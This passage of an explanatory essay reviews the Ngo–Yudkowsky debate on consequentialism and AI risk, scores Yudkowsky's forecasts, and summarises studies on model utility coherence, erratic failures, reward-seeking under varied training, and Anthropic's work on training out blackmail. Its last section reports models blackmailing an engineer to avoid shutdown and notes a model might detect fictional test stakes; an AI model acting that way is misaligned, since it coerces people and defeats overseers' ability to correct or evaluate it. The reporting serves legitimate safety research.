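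Wentworth had seen no experimental results when he made the prediction, and nobody who replied to him reported any. A success would help answer Ngo's question about whether the abstraction is crisp. But natural selection has been removing waste from bacteria for billions of years, so even a clear success would leave open how much waste AI training removes.

### How the exchange ended

By the end of the 14 September session, the disagreement seemed to depend surprisingly heavily on takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI will go from modest effects to overwhelming power. Soares guessed that much of Ngo's hope lay in a period of half-capable systems, when people could learn to align AI in practice and perhaps make the world safe. Yudkowsky did not expect a long period like that, though he said he would have no right to complain if it happened.

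Yudkowsky did name one thing he thought nobody could get an AI to do without the world ending: make two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells and put them on a plate. Ngo found this useful. The prediction could be proved wrong, but if it is right, nobody will survive to confirm it.

Rohin Shah's reaction to the debate also suggests that takeoff mattered a lot. He strongly agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that this is frightening, but he was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He told Yudkowsky in November that he expected AI's shallow heuristics to deepen gradually, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect a sharper change.

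Ngo closed the session by saying "I haven't yet changed my mind much". He expected his views to shift as he thought more, but probably not most of the way. He proposed to write longer essays and asked Yudkowsky for a fuller response to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky began a running commentary on it later that day and then debated Christiano.

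Yudkowsky had also asked whether Ngo demanded detailed predictions from Christiano's essay, and complained that people raise this kind of criticism very selectively. Ngo did apply it to himself in his document of 25 September, where he admitted that his own account of GPT-3 "loses points for being post-hoc", because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

Yudkowsky applied Ngo's standard when he judged other people. In their last session, he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had helped to build it at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction". He also said that a graph showing smooth progress in neural networks would not impress him much unless somebody had used it at the time to predict the right capabilities. His own reading of human evolution was also made in hindsight, so it seems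 open to the same objection.

Ngo's document contained a rival explanation of the human case. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two species separated fairly recently, so Ngo doubted that humans had acquired fundamentally new mental machinery. He put the difference down to bigger brains, a rich culture, and small adaptations that make people good at learning from one another. He predicted that chimpanzees with the same adaptations and upbringing could do a range of manual jobs. Nobody can easily run that experiment, so his explanation was no better tested than Yudkowsky's. But it does make the moon landings weaker evidence, because it is another possible explanation of how a species that evolved on the savanna reached the moon.

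At the end of the document, Ngo wrote that he had found the arguments about consequentialism "less convincing than I expected". He still thought AI risk was higher than he had believed before the debate, but for political reasons. He estimated that a joint AGI project between the United States and China, for example, would take about as much competent effort as the Apollo programme. He thought governments and wider society would probably put in about as much as they had put into fighting COVID.

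In the last session, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for an experiment whose results they would predict differently. Ngo suggested giving people of well below average intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, and that fluent answers about economics had little to do with the ability to do science. They agreed too much about mathematics to use it as a test, since both thought it needed shallower thinking than science does.

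Discussing a concrete problem, what it would take to invent nanotechnology, moved Ngo further towards Yudkowsky's view than the earlier defence of the theory had. Yudkowsky argued that inventing it would require new abstract concepts in a field where real tests are expensive and full simulations are impossible. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, although he wasn't sure how much of its appeal came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

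Soares saw two questions still open. One was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and in particular whether AIs that acquire it will quickly become frightening. The other was his earlier question about ending the period of acute danger without AI that is frightening. Ngo decided that his next step was to find concrete governance plans that excited him, which he expected to take quite a long time.

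### Expected utility after the debate

Yudkowsky has kept to his conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, warned general readers that the race to build superhuman AI will end humanity unless people change course. In 2021 he had allowed for a miracle. Like most subtitles, the book's, "why superhuman AI would kill us all", is unqualified.

Ngo came to see expected utility as a useful theory with large gaps. After leaving OpenAI, he began working on a broader theory of intelligent agency. He still thought expected utility worked very well in simple settings such as game theory. But it treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate, while real agents build both from the same concepts and revise those concepts as they learn. Agents also pick up habits by trial and error, often without knowing why the habits work.

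He saw another gap in how expected utility handles groups. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every cake equally, and they merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice's weight is 0.6, Bob's is 0.4 and there are ten cakes, the possible divisions include:

- All ten to Alice: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Five each: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- All ten to Bob: 0.4 × 10 = 4

If the merged agent gives more weight to Alice's preferences than to Bob's, Alice gets all the cakes. With equal weights, the agent would not care how it divided them. Ngo preferred procedures such as letting one person cut and the other choose, and he suggested that a single mind might also consist of parts that bargain, trade and vote. A reader objected that if Alice and Bob valued each extra cake less than the last, the weighted average would produce a sensible split. Ngo agreed, but answered that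 such mergers give each side a reason to lie beforehand about what it would lose and to break the deal later.

Ngo also criticised some of those who rejected Yudkowsky's picture. Advocates of shard theory describe a mind as a collection of "shards", learned influences that each become active in certain situations. In *ricraz's Shortform*, a page of his brief notes, Ngo complained that these advocates were so determined to rebut the idea of a rational maximiser that they ignored how rational agents emerge from such collections. For instance, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can grow into thoroughgoing utilitarianism.

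He was still working on how minds represent goals in February 2026, when he published *On Goal-Models*. One reader responded by citing the decision transformer, a model that learns from recorded games to predict what players do next. Its user specifies that the player eventually wins, and it outputs the moves it predicts such a player would make. It plays decently even though it has no utility function. Yudkowsky's argument about the broken time machine would apply here too, since such a system would still be dangerous if it became good enough at producing plans for the real world.

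## How have the theory and Yudkowsky's predictions fared?

Five years later, some of Yudkowsky's claims can be checked against events, and researchers have run experiments on the kind of AI he was talking about. These two kinds of evidence bear on different things, because many of his forecasts had little to do with expected utility. A wrong forecast may therefore count against his judgement but not against the theory, and a correct one may not support the theory.

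### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, quoted Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small team gains some new insights, works in a basement for a while and creates an AI that is smart enough to reprogram itself and then improves itself recursively. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data.

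Ngo thought this was a case of deferring too much to one abstraction, and that Yudkowsky was now doing the same with consequentialism. On 14 September 2021 he added that even powerful abstractions become messy in the real world.

Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake but described it differently. He said that people who imagine a project failing tend to picture an interesting stage, but it usually fails earlier for a boring reason. He called this the Law of Earlier Failure. For example, a start-up might worry about serving a million users, then collapse because it can't hire enough programmers, though its ideas about serving those users may have been good. Similarly, he had concentrated on how self-improvement would defeat Hanson's arguments for slow progress, and had not considered that those arguments might fail sooner because developers could make a lot of progress by training on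 thousands of chips.

Ngo replied that such a forecast depends on a hidden premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. If that premise is false, the forecast is false too, even if the abstraction is sound. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that if he was wrong about other things, he could well be wrong in similar ways. But he denied that events had refuted recursive self-improvement, which he had offered to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would reach that level.

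That seems a fair defence of the idea. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so self-improvement is a more pressing subject than it was in 2021. But these companies have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the argument would suggest, so their progress doesn't support the basement scenario. Hanson was wrong, though, to expect that AI would need separate training for many specific domains, and both Ngo and Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as evidence against him.

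Ngo's hidden premise also applies to the theory of planning. Consequentialism could correctly describe very powerful planners and still be a poor guide to the first AIs that can change the world, if people develop those AIs in another way.

In a later session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind?" He did not think his view of the future should let him know such things, except in "a rare flash of predictability". In 2014, for example, he had not foreseen that AI would master Go two years later. His position is consistent, but it means he has few early successes to set against the misses.

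### Garfinkel's list of misses

Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, collected some of those misses because he thought people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also listed the debate with Hanson, and argued that Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments about AI risk, including those from coherence, as far stronger than they were. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

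Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would give a better impression. One critic replied that about half of them came from a period whose opinions Yudkowsky had long since disavowed, and that the 2001 forecast included the words "only a guess". The critic also thought that the arguments about coherence and sudden progress were still right, and that it was unfair to ask Yudkowsky to confess to errors he doesn't believe he made. Another reader answered that a disavowed prediction is still part of his track record.

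A commenter also objected that people who never say anything bold never acquire a mixed record, and called such a record "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground.

Garfinkel later conceded that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop the one about coherence. He still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The two early forecasts support him, since both were dramatic and wrong, but they have almost no bearing on expected utility because Yudkowsky did not derive either date from it.

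### What he expected in 2021

The 2021 chats are a fairer test, because Yudkowsky stands by much more of what he said in them. He also often said how sure he was.

| Statement in 2021 | How sure he was | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simply enlarging GPT-3 would not produce an AI equal to humans | A suspicion | Unsettled |
| People might have impressively humanlike conversations with online anime companions | He "would not be surprised" | Correct |
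| AGI will kill everyone before self-driving cars are on the market | First "expect", then a very tentative guess | Wrong |
| GDP will stay on its previous trend until the world ends | He expected it, but was not confident | No clear break so far |
| An AI could prove theorems beyond human reach without being dangerous | His model allowed it but did not predict it | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis |

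He had put the first statement more specifically, saying that GPT-3 had not convinced him that a similar model with 300 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, would match a person. Nobody has tested this cleanly. Developers enlarged their models, but they also trained them to reason at length and to act, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. We therefore can't tell from the success of the resulting systems what size alone would have achieved.

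Yudkowsky's remark about self-driving cars was the boldest of his predictions and has fared worst. He withdrew the word "expect" two months later, calling it incautious. He doubted only that the builders of AGI could get a self-driving car approved and deployed in time, not that they could make one. Waymo was already selling driverless rides to the public near Phoenix when he made the remark, so he presumably meant wider deployment. But Waymo now sells them in several American cities.

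Yudkowsky had the same reason for his view of GDP. He thought regulation held the economy back more than technology did. He expected AI companions to spread because hardly anyone regulated them, whereas an AI that could design houses would still need permission to build them. He could even imagine AI reducing GDP by 5% through automated lawsuits and environmental objections. The trend has held up so far, but it would also have held up if AI were merely slow to spread through the economy.

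Yudkowsky had said he was "pretty fine" with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, but he had pictured a narrow machine that searched through a huge stock of shallow patterns. Much of the best mathematical work now comes from general-purpose models that also write software and act as agents. Ngo had predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He was right that AI would master difficult mathematics, but nobody has established whether it does so shallowly.

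Yudkowsky expected science to be harder. In the same session, he was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not write sound and correct science papers, and he thought much the same about GPT-5. He could not entirely rule out that people would manage it with shallow methods within five years, but it would surprise him. He was right about GPT-4. Since then, AI has contributed real results to mathematics and some of the sciences, which looks like the surprise he described. But he had also said that such a system would probably have learned something deep, which makes the prediction very hard to score without an independent measure of depth.

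Yudkowsky wrote in November 2021 that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which AI systems could dramatically raise world GDP and were being used to do so. No such period has occurred. But people have had several years to study and use capable AI that has not taken over, which is closer to what Ngo hoped for than to what Yudkowsky expected. It is not yet clear whether people will learn enough from this period.

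### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky's clearest success came against Paul Christiano. They looked for a question on which their predictions differed and settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

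In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold standard, and Christiano confirmed the result. He had proposed to score it in bits, where one bit means that one forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did. Treating the two figures as exactly 8% and 16%:

- Gold: 16 ÷ 8 = 2, which is 1 bit for Yudkowsky
- No gold: 92 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.10, which is about ⅛ of a bit for Christiano

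Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore closer, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which is normally the sixth. That forecast held up, since both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind somewhat less than one with it.

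Christiano did not think the bet revealed much about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He had also spent only a few hours on the question, in a field he had never worked in. He first suggested that if Yudkowsky won, observers who had trusted them equally should give him twice the weight, but then withdrew the suggestion as unreasonable.

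Yudkowsky pointed out that he had first offered several tests closer to his real disagreement with Christiano. One, which is still unresolved, was whether the world economy would double within any four-year period before the world ends. Yudkowsky thought this much less likely than Christiano did.

### Do capable AIs weigh outcomes as the theory says?

None of these forecasts came from expected utility. Yudkowsky made only one explicit advance prediction that did. He expected that a large trained network would, "by default, usually, roughly", give weights to outcomes and to the paths to them, and multiply the two weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

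Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested part of the theory on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers represented the value of each outcome as a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

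P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these curves to some of a model's choices and checked how well the curves predicted other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like the trader who swapped apples for oranges and back. Choosing between each pair by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

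In the next test, the values that models gave to gambles came closer to the gambles' expected utility as the models became more capable. This was also true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the possible winners of an election.

Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value just over 60% of the time.

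These results support Yudkowsky because the test could have failed. A utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour, but Mazeika and colleagues fitted values to outcomes, and the fit was worse for smaller models.

The support has limits, though. The models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not say that two options were impossible to compare, so the test could hardly have revealed the kind of incomplete preferences that Thornley described. The larger models also came to have similar values, which the researchers attributed to overlapping training text. A model might therefore be consistent because it has absorbed a consistent picture of what people tend to prefer. Yudkowsky's explanation was that solving hard problems forces a mind to become coherent, and this experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also tested stated preferences, not how an agent divides time or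 money between conflicting plans.

### Failures on hard tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, came at coherence from the other side. They asked whether AIs fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. To find out, they split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose an archer's arrows land alternately 3 cm to the left of the target and 1 cm to the right. On average they land 1 cm to the left, so bias² is 1. Each lands 2 cm from that average, so the variance is 4. The researchers called variance's share of the total, here 4 out of 5 or 80%, "error-incoherence".

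They gave models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks and safety tests, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

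Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. In one family of models, larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were more erratic or about the same, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

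Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which goes against Yudkowsky's picture. But they measure "incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as the model becomes much more reliable. For example, if total error falls from 20 to 1 while the share from variance rises from 50% to 90%, the variance itself falls from 10 to 0.9.

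Averaging several answers also reduced the variance, as expected. An agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again, but it can notice and correct mistakes, and carrying out a plan of the kind Soares compared to a laser would require that. The researchers' tasks also had clear right answers and, in their view, well-specified goals. They warned that consistent error could come to dominate as an AI improves if people train it on a badly specified goal. The experiments did not cover that case, which is close to the one that worries Yudkowsky.

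The two studies are compatible, since a model can rank short descriptions consistently and still lose track of what it is doing in a long task. A more direct test of Yudkowsky's prediction would give an agent a fixed budget and several competing projects, then change the projects' payoffs and chances of success to see whether the agent adjusted its spending to match.

### Does varied training favour general strategies?

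Yudkowsky had also claimed that training tends to find shared patterns before separate tricks. On a related question, *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of when reinforcement learning will produce an AI that thinks about how to get reward, rather than one with habits that happen to earn it.

In the model, more varied training favours the reward-seeker. If an AI's 1,000 practice rounds are spread over 10 types of task, a trick that works on only one type gets about 100 rounds of practice, and with 100 types it gets about 10. Working out what earns reward can benefit from all 1,000 rounds in either case. Even if this strategy is very rare at first, enough variety can make it prevail over the narrow tricks.

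In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for these dynamics. It similarly predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward.

This gives Yudkowsky's claim about shared patterns a mechanism people can examine, which he had not managed to give Ngo. But the result depends on how common each strategy is at the start and how well it works, and developers would have to measure both in real systems. Also, an AI that seeks reward in training does not necessarily have stable preferences about the world outside training.

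### Can training instil firm constraints?

On 14 September Ngo had asked about an agent that turns down money because of a concept such as honour, and about the human instinct not to kill. People do not seem to experience these as means to an end. Yudkowsky answered that this showed only how poorly people understand their own consequentialism. He also doubted that the instinct was universal, since by his recollection 40% of deaths among Yanomami men, in the Amazon, came from fighting within the tribe. Ngo hoped that designers could train an AI to have dispositions that hold even when acting against them would benefit it.

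*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Anthropic had earlier found that, in fictional scenarios written to elicit such behavior, models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried different ways of training this behavior out of older Claude models.

Including reasons in the training helped a great deal. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that in one test, training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning to those responses cut it to 3%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that imitated the test. Training directly on cases like the test improved the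 test score but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic wrote in its summary, *Teaching Claude why*, that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time.

Training on one kind of situation changed behaviour in a very different one, which is encouraging for Ngo. It is less clear that the models now have a firm constraint. Suppose one AI will not blackmail anyone, whatever the gain, and another gives blackmail a value of −1,000. If avoiding shutdown is worth 10 to each of them, neither will blackmail the engineer, and both will get a perfect score. But the second would do it for something worth 2,000, as expected utility theory predicts. Researchers would have to raise the stakes a long way to tell the two apart, and a capable model might realise that the stakes were fictional.
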